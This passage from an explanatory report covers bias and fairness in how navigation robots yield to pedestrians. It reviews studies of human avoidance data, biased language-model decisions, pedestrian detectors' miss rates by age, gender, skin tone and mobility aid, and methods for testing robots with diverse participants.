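All these methods learn from people at some point, and people don't treat everyone they pass alike. In *Seeing racial avoidance on New York City streets*, Dietrich and Sands (2023) placed Black or white confederates (people working with the researchers) on pavements in two New York neighbourhoods. They used public traffic cameras to measure how much distance 3,552 pedestrians kept from the confederates. The pedestrians, 93 per cent of whom appeared not to be Black, kept about 4 inches (10 centimetres) further from the Black confederates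 than from the white ones.

Frese (2025), in *Report for the Nature Human Behaviour Mass Reproduction Initiative*, reran the analysis and got the same results. Many of the alternative methods he tried also supported them, but not all did. The gap is 3.43 per cent of the pavement's width, which is small enough for the choice of method to matter.

A study in Berlin gives weaker support. Legewie, Shiffer-Sebba and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "Seeing racial avoidance on New York City streets"*, compared how people passed white bystanders in jeans and Muslim bystanders of Middle Eastern descent wearing jalabiyas, a long religious garment. People stayed about 15 centimetres further from the Muslim bystanders on average. But some streets showed the opposite pattern, and the overall difference was statistically significant under one way of calculating uncertainty but not another. The clothes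 also differed, so the study can't separate a reaction to ethnicity from a reaction to the garment.

Evidence from drivers supports the same conclusion. For *Racial bias in driver yielding behavior at crosswalks* (2015), three Black and three white men took turns waiting to cross at a marked crossing without signals in Portland, Oregon. Twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men before a driver yielded, and the Black men waited 32 per cent longer. With only six men, some of the difference could come from how each one stood or dressed. Car drivers also have a different view and different habits from someone steering a delivery robot.

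A longer wait is plainly worse for the person waiting, but a wider berth can be a sign of either courtesy or avoidance. People leave more room for a wheelchair user so that she can steer, and they may leave more room for a Black stranger because they want to avoid him. The recorded gap is the same in both cases, so a robot that copies it can't distinguish between them.

On a wide pavement, an extra 10 centimetres of clearance may do no harm, and some people would welcome it. In a narrow corridor, a robot that requires a wider gap around Black people will more often calculate that it can't get past them and stop in their way or turn back. Many comfort scores treat more clearance as better, so a robot that avoided Black pedestrians would appear especially considerate towards them.

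### Why deleting race labels doesn't help much

Deleting any record of race before training leaves the unequal gaps in the data, because they are in the paths themselves. A planner that works from camera images can learn to link the wider gap with skin colour or clothing without racial labels.

The Ratatouille planner receives only people's positions, going back up to two and a half seconds. A planner like this can't see anyone's race, but it can still learn differences between places. Suppose pedestrians leave 100 centimetres for white people and 110 for Black people. On a street where one passer-by in ten is Black, a robot that copies the average will leave everyone 101 centimetres. On a street where eight in ten are Black, it will leave 108. If a company trains a separate planner for each neighbourhood, its robots will therefore leave more room in neighbourhoods where more of the passers-by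 are Black.

Deleting the labels also makes the problem harder to find, because nobody can compare how the robot treats different groups. It would be better to collect the labels with people's consent, keep them out of the planner, and let an auditor use a protected copy.

### Who is missing from the datasets

SCAND has become a common starting point for learned navigation, but the people in it come from a narrow group. Four people drove the robots with joysticks around the University of Texas at Austin, where they met mostly students and faculty (Karnan, 2024, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*). Such a campus has few children or people over 75. The million preferences that Seneviratne and colleagues collected add the opinions of eight people but no new passers-by.

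Other datasets have similar limits. Han and colleagues, who built the Ratatouille planner, also recorded on a campus. They report that most datasets used for cloning contain one to ten hours of data. The ACME recordings from five countries cover more kinds of place but still come from a limited number of sites.

Some researchers have deliberately included disabled people in their studies. *GuideNav* (2025) draws on interviews with 32 blind and low-vision people, whose average age was about 65, and on observation of seven guide-dog users and one cane user. But it was meant to inform the design of robots that guide blind people, so it offers little evidence about how a delivery robot should yield to them.

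Rare encounters have little effect on training. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 encounters, five of them with wheelchair users. A planner that handles those five badly and all the others perfectly is still right 99.5 per cent of the time. Giving the five examples more weight would help somewhat, but the planner might then learn the habits of five particular people. A better remedy is to pay wheelchair users, older people and families to take part in recordings, and to let them say which encounters went well.

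Hurtado and colleagues warn that a robot trained without people who have movement impairments may predict their paths wrongly and get in their way. They also describe an earlier study of an assistive robot that left women out of its corridor tests, citing research on sex differences in spatial problem solving. A robot that does well in such a test may still work poorly around women.

### Language models and discrimination

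Robots that use language models can pick up prejudice from text as well as from movement. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B on 16 robot tasks. Each prompt described a person by a trait such as nationality, religion, age or disability. The team compared how likely each model was to complete the prompt with different answers, such as that the robot should stand close, at a moderate distance or far away.

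Both models treated some groups differently from others. When asked what distance people would prefer, GPT-3.5 chose "far" only for autistic people, while Mistral chose it for Jewish people and atheists. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people in a task about working together. Mistral rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks. GPT-3.5 also gave low rescue priority to white and non-disabled people, so the bias didn't always go against disadvantaged groups.

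None of the 16 tasks involved yielding. The closest were about which of two people to help in a hotel lobby or approach first in a museum. No robot moved, and much stronger models have since replaced the two that were tested. The results show that a personal trait in a prompt can change a robot's decision, but not how a current model would behave at a doorway. Someone could easily test that by adding a prompt about which of two people the robot should let through first.

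A later experiment came closer to navigation. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models to route a robot to one of two staff members whose offices were equally far away. One was "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and the other "Mary, 55 years old, American". All three models consistently sent the robot to Mary, which gave her all the work. The two differed in sex, age and origin, so the test can't show which of these mattered.

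The team then randomly altered the personal details before giving them to the models. The more they altered the details, the more evenly the models shared out the work. This works when a trait arrives as text that a filter can change, but a robot's camera image still shows the person. Random changes would also hide information the robot needs, such as whether someone uses a wheelchair. For yielding, it would be simpler to give the model only widths, speeds and distances.

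### Correcting a robot after it has learned

Hurtado and colleagues propose that a robot should go through a second stage, "relearning", once it is at work. The aim is to find and correct any group disparity, meaning a difference between groups of people in how the robot detects, avoids, delays or yields to them. It has four steps:

1. The robot logs its encounters, including distances, speeds and any collisions.
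2. A program sorts the log into clusters of similar behaviour, such as long waits or wide detours.
3. It measures how strongly each cluster is related to a protected trait, such as race or gender.
4. If the relationship exceeds a set threshold, the robot loses points in its reward and learns a new way to behave.

A hospital robot, for example, might learn from past records that women wait longer for treatment, and so let them wait longer for medicine. The second stage should find this cluster of long waits, mostly women's, and penalise it.

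Hurtado and colleagues illustrated the proposal with three imagined cases but did not run it on a robot. A follow-up review, *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022), describes the idea again and calls real-world experiments crucial before anyone deploys such a system.

In the nearest test, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot waiter serving customers who raised their hands (*Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance*). They gave the robot each customer's race, age and disability, and halved its reward whenever a detector flagged its behaviour as biased. With one learning method, the overall bias score fell by about 22 per cent, and the gap between groups in how often the robot responded late fell from 0.09 to 0.034.

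The gap in how often the robot came dangerously close to people, the most serious kind of bias, nearly doubled from 0.079 to 0.147. The overall score still improved because it is an average. A robot that yields would need a separate limit on each kind of harm. The test is also weak evidence about how a robot would treat passers-by, because a waiter answers requests, and a pavement robot doesn't know the race or age of the people it meets.

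The proposal's biggest practical problem is that robots rarely have demographic data. Hurtado and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that unusual clusters could raise an alarm even without such data. An alarm could show that the robot often makes slow-moving people wait, but a cluster couldn't reveal that the robot avoids Black people unless someone found out the race of the people in it.

A robot also takes a long time to collect enough data on rare groups. Suppose it yields to 80 per cent of people on foot but only 60 per cent of wheelchair users. It would need about 36 encounters with wheelchair users to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If one passer-by in 200 uses a wheelchair, the robot would have to meet about 7,200 people to get that many encounters, and it would treat wheelchair users worse in the meantime.

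An automatic penalty could also make the robot treat people worse. The robot might remove the difference by yielding less to people on foot, or it might unlearn a justified difference, such as slowing down near someone unsteady. And if it keeps changing its behaviour, the tests it passed before release no longer show how it behaves. It would be safer to use the clusters to alert a person, who would investigate and test any change before the robots receive it.

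A designer can also limit what the robot can learn. Hurtado and colleagues discuss a method that infers costs from human behaviour but lets the robot choose only actions that satisfy fixed constraints, such as keeping to the right. The hospital's doorway specification could serve as the constraints. The robot could then learn from people how to approach the door and where to wait, but it could not learn from any recording to enter while someone was coming through.

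## Whether the robot detects everyone equally well

The rule that keeps the hospital robot out of an occupied doorway works only if the robot detects the person there. A detector's miss rate is the share of people present whom it fails to detect. If that rate is higher for one group, or the detector picks up that group's members later, the robot will yield to them less often or more abruptly, even if its planner treats everyone alike.

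A robot that fails to recognize someone as a person may still avoid hitting her, because many robots have a safety laser that stops them in front of anything solid. But it won't predict where she is walking, and it may pass as close to her as it would to a litter bin.

### Age, gender and skin tone

The most detailed comparison of groups comes from research on cars. In *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023), later published in a journal as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street photographs. Four recognise many kinds of object (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN), and the other four are designed specifically for pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). The photographs came from four datasets of European and American streets, one recorded entirely at night.

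Two annotators independently judged whether each pedestrian looked male or female, and child or adult, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The annotators labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing blocking the view of them. One American dataset, BDD100K, already had labels for light or dark skin. A person counted as detected if the detector drew a box whose overlap with the correct box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

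| Comparison | Miss rates, averaged over eight detectors | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.89% and 23.75% | 20.14 |
| Children and adults, by day | 41.25% and 18.80% | 22.45 |
| Children and adults, at night | 63.20% and 37.72% | 25.48 |
| Women and men | 21.52% and 20.32% | 1.19 |
| Women and men, by day | 17.32% and 17.24% | 0.09 |
| Women and men, at night | 36.57% and 33.20% | 3.37 |
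| Light-skinned and dark-skinned people | 30.15% and 29.71% | 0.44 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults in every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. Choosing an accurate detector doesn't solve the problem, since Faster R-CNN missed 5 per cent of adults but 26 per cent of children.

The gap between children and adults is 20.14 points overall, but between 22 and 25 points when the two groups are compared in the same lighting. The overall gap can be smaller because the detectors missed a larger share of both groups at night, and roughly a quarter of the adults but only an eighth of the children appeared in night-time pictures. The night-time figure is less certain because the night-only dataset contained just 68 labelled children.

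Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap hardly changed. The imbalance in the test pictures therefore doesn't explain the gap, but a shortage of children in the training pictures still could. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in six datasets that engineers commonly use to train cars' detectors. About 1 per cent of those people looked younger than 14.

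The gender gap appeared only after dark, when all eight detectors missed women more often than men, six of them significantly. Annotators' mistakes may hide part of this gap, since randomly mislabelling some men as women and some women as men makes the two groups look more alike. Fernández Llorca and colleagues' five annotators did not all agree on the sex of 14 to 42 per cent of people, depending on the dataset, though that counts "unclear" as a disagreement.

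Rain raised the miss rate from 18 to 29 per cent for adults and from 39 to 51 per cent for children, so the gap between them stayed about the same. A robot that delivers meals will also miss more people of all ages in the rain if its camera is affected in the same way.

### Why reports on skin tone disagree

In the first version of their paper, posted in August 2023, Li and colleagues reported that detection was 7.52 percentage points less accurate for dark-skinned people. In the revised version, it is 0.44 points less accurate for light-skinned people. Both versions use 3,513 skin-tone labels, so the team didn't get the new figure by adding people, but it isn't clear what changed. In the revised introduction, they still say that detectors show significant bias by skin tone, just before giving the 0.44-point gap.

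The new average also combines gaps that run in opposite directions. RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points. ALFNet, CSP and MGAN missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1 to 3 points, though chance could explain those differences. A robot uses one particular detector, so its maker needs the figures for that detector, not an average near zero.

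Two papers from 2019, both summarised in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), gave earlier evidence of such gaps. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found that precision, the share of a detector's reports that are correct, was 2.8 per cent lower for darker-skinned people in poor light. Brandão found that detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Both papers tested older detectors, so neither figure is a good estimate for a robot built today. Precision also doesn't measure how often a detector misses people. The eight detectors in the 2023 study also date from 2021 or earlier.

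### Size, pose and hidden legs

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size. Children took up less of the picture than adults, and the pedestrians the detectors missed were smaller than those they found. This is plausible, but the team didn't compare children with adults who appeared equally tall. A 1.1-metre child 5.2 metres away looks about as tall as a 1.7-metre adult 8 metres away. If apparent size were the only cause, the detectors should find the two equally often.

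Khoshkdahan and colleagues did check for size when they studied pose. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed from cars in 31 European cities, and used software to classify each person's legs, elbows and direction. At a confidence threshold of 25 per cent, the average differences were as follows.

| Harder to detect | Easier to detect | Gap in miss rate, in percentage points |
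|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows fairly straight | An elbow bent by 90 degrees or more | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |

They then repeated the analysis with only the larger half of the pedestrians, those more than 110 pixels tall. The gaps changed by at most 1.4 points, and none reversed. Size therefore explains little of the difference between poses. The study has no age labels, though, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap between children and adults comes from size.

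Pose matters for yielding because people with their legs together are usually standing still. Someone who stops beside a doorway to let the robot through may become harder to detect just when the robot needs to recognize that she is yielding. A person crossing in front of the robot also presents a side view.

Hiding a person's legs affected detection more than any pose did. Hiding an ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for a wrist, elbow or shoulder and 4.7 for part of the head. The researchers give the example of a pedestrian behind a parked car. A planter, suitcase or pushchair on a pavement could have the same effect. A walking frame might also partly hide its user's legs from a robot in front of her, though nobody in this study was labelled as using one.

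Designers can reduce these gaps by lowering the confidence the detector needs to report a person. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues required 75 per cent confidence, Cascade R-CNN missed 10.8 per cent of pedestrians. With no minimum, it missed 1.2 per cent, and every gap between poses was below 1 percentage point. The drawback is that the robot may mistake a poster or a coat on a hook for a person and stop needlessly.

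### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

There is little evidence on how well detectors recognise people with mobility aids. Ordinary driving datasets hardly include them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found that wheelchair users made up less than 1 per cent of the people they labelled. Most detectors have therefore had few examples of wheelchair users to learn from, though this figure doesn't show how often detectors miss them.

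Detectors can find wheelchairs well after suitable training. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, filmed people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montréal car park, then trained seven detectors on the recordings. Beyer, Hermans and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Person Detection in 2D Range Data*, used more than ten hours of indoor recordings to train a detector for a robot with a laser 37 centimetres above the floor. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and a detector scores higher if it finds more people and makes fewer false reports. The two columns come from different tests, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

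| Person | Best camera detector in Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau | Laser detector in Beyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 66 | 68 |
| In a wheelchair | 89 | 83 |
| Walking with a walker | 47 | 82 |
| With a cane | 16 | Not tested |

Wheelchairs may be easier to detect because they are large and have a distinctive shape. Canes scored very low at least partly because the camera detectors often labelled cane users as pedestrians without an aid. A robot that made this mistake would still yield, but it wouldn't leave extra room for the cane.

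Neither test shows how robots treat mobility-aid users on a real pavement. In Montréal, a camera 4 metres up a pole filmed graduate students acting out scenes with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. All the filming was done in one day, so the detectors were tested on the same equipment they were trained on. The laser recordings included more models of equipment, but *DROW* (2016), which describes how the team first collected them, mentions only one motorised wheelchair. One person also kept moving around with a wheelchair or walker so that the robot would record enough of them.

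Other datasets fill some of the gaps. Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot*, used a depth camera to track people and sort them by whether they walked unaided or used a wheelchair, crutches or a walker. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) points out that their 17,000 images are all from indoors, and describes a separate collection of 5,819 images that includes mobility scooters, like the one Mark Chaney was riding in West Hollywood. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, present 467 images for testing whether software can tell manual from powered chairs. Telling them apart could help a vehicle fit a chair on board, but the test doesn't measure how many wheelchair users a robot overlooks.

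None of these studies takes a detector already working on delivery robots and counts the wheelchair users it misses.

### From car cameras to low lasers

The miss rates from pictures taken from cars don't transfer directly to a slow robot. A car has to detect people tens of metres away, where a child may be only 50 pixels tall. A delivery robot mostly needs to detect people within about 10 metres, where the same child fills much more of the picture. The age gap should shrink at that range if small size causes most of it, but much of it may remain if the detector was trained on too few pictures of children.

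At close range, a robot's knee-high camera may show only an adult's legs and coat, while a child's whole body still fits in the frame. Beyer and colleagues note that cameras on robots often fail to detect people who are very close. Li and colleagues left people who were substantially hidden out of their comparison, so it doesn't cover many encounters at a busy doorway.

A miss in one picture is also less serious for a robot that takes ten pictures a second. Suppose it needs three detections in a row before it treats something as a person. With the average miss rates for adults and children, and if each picture were an independent try, it would need about 0.5 seconds for an adult and 1.1 for a child. If the robot and the child approach each other at a combined 2.7 metres per second, they get about 1.4 metres closer during the extra delay. But a detector that misses a child in one picture will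 probably miss her in the next, so the tries aren't independent, and the robot would detect many children quickly and a few very late.

Many indoor robots rely on a 2D laser, which measures distances in a single horizontal plane. *2D vs. 3D LiDAR-based Person Detection on Mobile Robots* (Jia, Hermans and Leibe, 2021) compares these with 3D lasers, which scan several planes and so capture more of a person's shape. A 2D laser provides its own light and doesn't record skin colour, so there is little reason to expect the camera's night-time gender gap or its skin-tone gaps to appear in the same form.

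But a flat laser can create other differences between groups, because some programs look for pairs of legs in the scan. Beyer and colleagues point out that this fails for wheelchair users and for people whose legs are covered by coats, dresses, saris or lab coats. The robot might therefore overlook more women than men in one town, and more doctors than visitors in a hospital, and an audit that compared only skin tones would miss both problems.

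The height of the laser also affects whom the robot detects. A beam 90 centimetres above the floor passes over a toddler 85 centimetres tall. At 37 centimetres, it hits an adult's shins or a wheelchair's wheels, but may miss a cane. If the beams are half a degree apart, the gaps between them are 2.6 centimetres wide at a distance of 3 metres, so a cane 2 centimetres thick can fit between two of them.

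Low lasers are also easily blocked. *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (2021) reports that flat lasers were the weakest sensors overall in an industrial test, partly because objects near the floor hid people. The lasers did much better in an uncluttered storage area. A suitcase or planter that hides someone's legs can therefore cause the laser to miss them and, judging by the results on hidden joints, also make the camera less reliable. Adding a second sensor helps most if it is mounted at a different height.

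### Detecting someone at 8 metres or at 3

A robot that detects someone late can fail to yield properly even if it never hits anyone. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It covers 0.45 metres before braking and 1.5² / (2 × 1), or about 1.1 metres, while braking, so it needs about 1.6 metres and 1.8 seconds to stop.

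| | First detected at 8 m | First detected at 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time to spare if the person is standing still | 4.3 s | 0.95 s |
| Time to spare if she walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s | 1.3 s | None |

The robot can avoid hitting a person who is standing still whether it detects her at 8 metres or at 3. At 8 metres, it can slow gradually or move to one side while she is still far enough away to see what it is doing. At 3 metres, it has less than a second before it must start an emergency stop, which may startle her even if the robot stops well short of her.

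Someone walking towards the robot covers another 2.5 metres while it stops, so it has to start reacting when she is 4.1 metres away. If it first detects her at 3 metres and she keeps walking, they will meet while the robot is still moving at about 0.6 metres per second. She will probably stop or step aside instead, and so yield to the robot. If it detects her at 8 metres, it can brake half as hard and still stop nearly 70 centimetres short of her.

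One leg-tracking program that Beyer and colleagues tested found almost nobody more than 7 metres away, because a leg at that distance reflected only one or two of the laser's beams. A robot using it could not reliably begin moving aside at 8 metres, the distance at which the residential robot in *Look Further* does.

The designer should base the robot's speed on the people it detects latest. If it detects most adults at 8 metres but some small children only at 3 metres, it would have to travel no faster than about 0.95 metres per second to stop half a metre short of a child walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. The robot could go faster on an empty, open pavement and keep to the lower speed outside a school, where a child may step out from behind a parked car.

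## Testing whether a robot yields properly and evenly

A robot that slows down outside a school may still stop in a child's way, so its designer has to test what it does on meeting people as well as how early it detects them. The work goes best in this order:

1. State the expected behaviour.
2. Choose the encounters.
3. Choose the measures.
4. Recruit people.
5. Run matched trials.
6. Analyse the results by group.
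7. Keep monitoring after release.

"Yields to pedestrians" is too vague to test. The hospital's doorway specification is better because it states exactly when and where the robot must wait, so someone watching a video can mark each encounter as a pass or a fail.

The team should also set its pass marks before it sees any results. For example, it might require no contact and, for every group, yielding in at least 95 per cent of encounters and an average delay of under one second. The team has to use judgement in choosing these numbers, but if it sets them afterwards, it can pick whichever measure makes its robot look best.

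### Choosing the encounters

*A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (Pirk, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes five encounters that any laboratory can stage with one robot and one person.

| Encounter | What the person does | Who yields |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Walks straight towards the robot | The robot, early |
| Crossing, no gesture | Keeps walking across the robot's path | The robot, by stopping completely |
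| Crossing, with gesture | Stops and waves the robot on | The person |
| Narrow doorway | Comes through the other way | Whoever reaches the door second |
| Blind corner | Meets the robot at the corner | The robot, unless it avoids the meeting altogether |

After each run, the person rates four or five statements, such as "The robot obstructed my path", from 1 to 5. A run takes up to 45 seconds and the ratings take up to 40. The team staged every encounter ten times in each of two places, so the runs and ratings add up to less than two and a half hours, not counting reset time.

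Like other rules based on arrival time, the doorway rule favors whoever moves faster. A robot could pass this test by reaching the door before a man with a walking frame every time, and so never yielding to him.

Francis and colleagues propose describing each test encounter on a "scenario card", so that other teams can repeat it or find the same situation in their recordings. The card gives the layout, the robot's task, what the person intends to do, the ideal outcome and the ways the robot can fail. Their card for a head-on meeting requires the robot to go round the person.

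Only three of the 17 example encounters listed specify who goes first at a contested spot. In two of them, whoever is leaving a room goes first, and in the third, a person who has signalled the robot to wait crosses first. At an ordinary crossing, the ideal outcome is that both pass without a collision, which a robot could achieve by making the person stop.

None of these encounters involves a kerb ramp or specifies that the person uses a mobility aid. A team testing a delivery robot would have to write those cards itself. One based on Emily Ackerman's experience in Pittsburgh might look like this:

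| Part of the card | Kerb ramp |
|---|---|
| Layout | A mock road crossing, away from traffic, with one ramp at the far side |
| Robot's task | Cross in the opposite direction, using the same ramp |
| Person's behaviour | Cross in a wheelchair at her usual speed |
| Ideal outcome | The robot waits clear of the ramp until she is on the pavement |
| Failures | The robot stops on the ramp, or she has to slow down, stop or steer round it |
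| When to count it | She is on the crossing and the robot is within 5 metres of the ramp |

Francis and colleagues warn that scripting people too tightly can exclude natural behavior. If a participant turns back when she sees the robot, the team should record that and not discard the run.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests and measures for comparing planners. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) found 130 papers from January 2020 to July 2025 and analysed 85 that proposed a way for robots to navigate. Of these, 38 used no social measure. Only 16 surveyed people who had been in the same space as the robot, and only six of those compared their planner with another team's. Of the 69 papers that measured anything, 36 gave no reason for their choice of measures.

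The four most common social measures were the smallest distance to a person, the share of time the robot kept a set distance, a penalty for entering personal space, and the estimated risk of collision. All four describe how close the robot and the person came or might come, so they can't show which one gave way.

Experts' priorities help explain this. For *How Do Robot Experts Measure the Success of Social Robot Navigation?* (2024), Tsoi, Romero and Vázquez asked eight roboticists to rank ten common measures. In their abstract, they call avoiding collisions the only universally important measure, and in their results, seven of the eight experts ranked it first. The experts' other priorities varied with the robot's job and their own jobs. Engineers cared more about how the robot moved, while managers cared more about measures such as how many tasks it completed.

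None of the ten measures records who gave way or how long people had to wait. One of them is the time the robot spends not moving, which would normally count against a robot that waits at a doorway.

Common benchmarks don't report results by group either. Francis and colleagues compare nine of them on more than 20 characteristics, none of which is a breakdown by age, disability or gender. The 33 measures that Chhetri and colleagues list also lack one. Two of the nine benchmarks represent people as moving cylinders, and the only wheelchair in the comparison is one of the robots. The closest thing to a varied population is in a simulator whose pedestrians can be indifferent, surprised, curious, fearful or aggressive.

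*Humanoid Factors* (2026), which proposes design principles for humanoid robots, calls evaluation by demographic group essential "where appropriate and lawful". Teams that want such results currently have to produce them themselves.

### Measuring who gave way

Six measures together cover most of what matters in an encounter.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Yield rate | Encounters in which the robot let the person pass first or undisturbed, divided by all encounters in which their paths conflicted | Leaves out people who turned back early, if the count starts too late |
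| Clearance | Smallest gap between the robot and the person or her mobility aid | Is the same whoever made the gap |
| Delay imposed | Her time with the robot minus her time on the same route without it | Ignores effort and worry |
| Person's share of the avoidance | How much of the predicted collision her own movements removed | Can give a stopped robot no credit |
| Time of first visible yielding | Seconds before they would have met when an observer first sees the robot slow or turn | Says nothing about where the robot ends up |
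| Person's rating | Her answers straight after the encounter | Depends on what she expected |

A team measuring a robot's yield rate should choose carefully which encounters to count. Suppose wheelchair users see a robot coming and wait at the wide end of a pavement for it to pass. If the team counts only encounters in which the two came within 2 metres of each other, it will miss these cases and the robot's yield rate will be too high. The team should therefore start counting before either party reacts, for example when they are 10 metres apart and on course to meet.

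Clearance can't distinguish a robot that gives way from one that makes everybody else move. In *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025), Wenzel and Probst simulated a robot and a person approaching each other from 20 metres apart. The average clearance was 1.18 metres whether only the person moved aside or only the robot did, and every other distance-based or predictive measure they tried was also the same in both cases. The robot that never gave way scored better on measures of smoothness because it never had to turn.

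Wenzel and Probst therefore measure each party's share of the avoidance. They treat the robot and the person as circles with radii r₁ and r₂, and predict the smallest distance d between their centres if both keep their present speed and direction. The predicted overlap is 1 − d / (r₁ + r₂), or zero if that is negative. At each moment, the program calculates how much each party's latest change in speed or direction reduced the predicted overlap, then adds up each party's reductions.

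If the two radii total 0.6 metres and the paths meet exactly, the overlap is 1. The person veers until the predicted distance is 0.45 metres, which cuts the overlap to 0.25. The robot then turns enough to remove the rest, so the person has done 75 per cent of the avoiding.

This measure gives a robot no credit for stopping dead when it meets someone exactly head-on, because the person is still on course to hit it and the overlap stays at 1. That seems right for the airport robot that halted in front of a couple, but it would be wrong for a robot that stopped well back from a doorway and left someone room to come through and turn.

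A measure that rewards only stopping can count freezing as yielding. Vaglio and colleagues define a "Yielding Score" as the share of time a robot is almost stationary while someone is within 1.5 metres and roughly in front of it. In their simulations, a standard older planner scored 64.5 per cent and their own scored 32.4 per cent. But the older planner also ran out of time on 20.1 per cent of its trips, compared with 0.7 per cent for theirs, and they suspect that some of its apparent yielding was freezing. A robot that moved out of someone's way without stopping would also score zero.

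To measure how much a robot delays someone, the team needs to know how long the same person takes without it. *A Study in Zucker* (Day and Karamouzas, 2024) compared people's speed, travel time, path and safety as they crossed a lobby with and without a robot 42 centimetres tall. It found no significant difference between a robot that drove straight ahead at a constant speed and two that anticipated people's movements. With only six participants, this is weak evidence that anticipation doesn't help. The comparison with robot-free crossings is still worth copying, because it captures delay even when someone slows down long before the robot gets close.

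An observer should use video taken at the person's eye level to time when the robot first visibly yields. The robot's log can show when braking began, but nobody walking towards the robot will notice a drop from 0.8 to 0.75 metres per second.

### Who takes part and who judges

Developers are poor test subjects for their own robot. Francis and colleagues report several cases in which robots that had a good record around their developers later hit visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way.

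Students are easy to recruit, but testing only with them leaves out many of the people a robot will meet. Day and Karamouzas's six participants were engineering graduate students aged 23 to 30 with no known difficulty walking. A team testing a pavement robot should recruit people who use manual and powered wheelchairs, scooters, walking frames, canes and guide dogs, as well as deaf people, older adults, children with their parents, and people pushing prams. It should pay them and offer its questions aloud or in sign language where needed.

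Disabled participants should also help decide what counts as a failure, before the team sets its pass marks. They may care about more than delay, as did the wheelchair user who minded inconveniencing others more than waiting.

The person in the encounter should judge whether the robot yielded properly, because onlookers miss problems. In one of Pirk and colleagues' blind-corner runs, the robot drove onto someone's foot. An outside observer could hardly have noticed, but the person strongly agreed that the robot had nearly collided with them head-on.

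Even when a robot hits no one, people judge its movement differently depending on where they watch from. For *Point of View* (2026), Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues used virtual reality to show 24 people a robot passing through a group of pedestrians. Participants found the same movements significantly more disturbing from the position of the nearest pedestrian, 0.95 metres from the robot, than from above or from the far side of the group. A designer who watches from above, with people shown as dots on a screen, may therefore underestimate how unpleasant a close pass feels. Ratings of how friendly and trustworthy the robot seemed did not differ significantly between the overhead view and the nearest pedestrian's. The participants were 27 on average and didn't encounter a real robot, so the study can't show how large the effect would be for an older person on a pavement.

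People's ratings aren't enough, though. A blind person may not know that the robot has moved aside for her, and someone used to worse treatment may rate a ten-second wait as fine. The team should compare the ratings with the recorded delays and look into any large mismatch.

Volunteers may also like robots more than other people do. To check, researchers can interview passers-by just after they encounter the robot, as Agrawal and colleagues say an earlier team did with a cleaning robot at a railway station. These interviews will miss anyone who crossed the road to avoid the robot, so someone should count those people from a distance.

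### Running matched trials

A matched trial keeps everything the same except the person. The robot runs the same software version at the same place and speed, and participants go through the encounters in random order so that practice doesn't favour one group.

Even so, the team has to choose whether to match people's arrival times or their starting distances. For everyone to reach a crossing point after four seconds, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second has to start 5.6 metres away and someone moving at 0.8 has to start 3.2 metres away. This shows whether the robot treats them alike when their timing is the same. If both start 5.6 metres away, the slower person takes seven seconds, and the trial shows whether the robot uses the extra time to go first. A fair test includes both versions, because the robot might pass one and fail the other.

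The instructions given to participants also affect what a test can show. Pirk and colleagues told people which path to walk and that they could expect the robot to yield. This is a good way to find out whether it will, because if a participant politely steps aside, researchers can't tell whether the robot would have yielded. But it also tells people what the researchers hope to see, and it doesn't show what happens when a stranger meets the robot without instructions. A team testing a robot should run some trials in which people keep walking and others in which they act as they normally would.

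The first tests should use a mannequin, because nobody should keep walking towards a robot before tests have shown that it will stop. Mannequins also suit encounters too dangerous to stage with a person, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. The team can repeat the same movement 50 times with a mannequin, and seating one in a real wheelchair can reveal whether the robot measures clearance from the rider's body and ignores the footrests.

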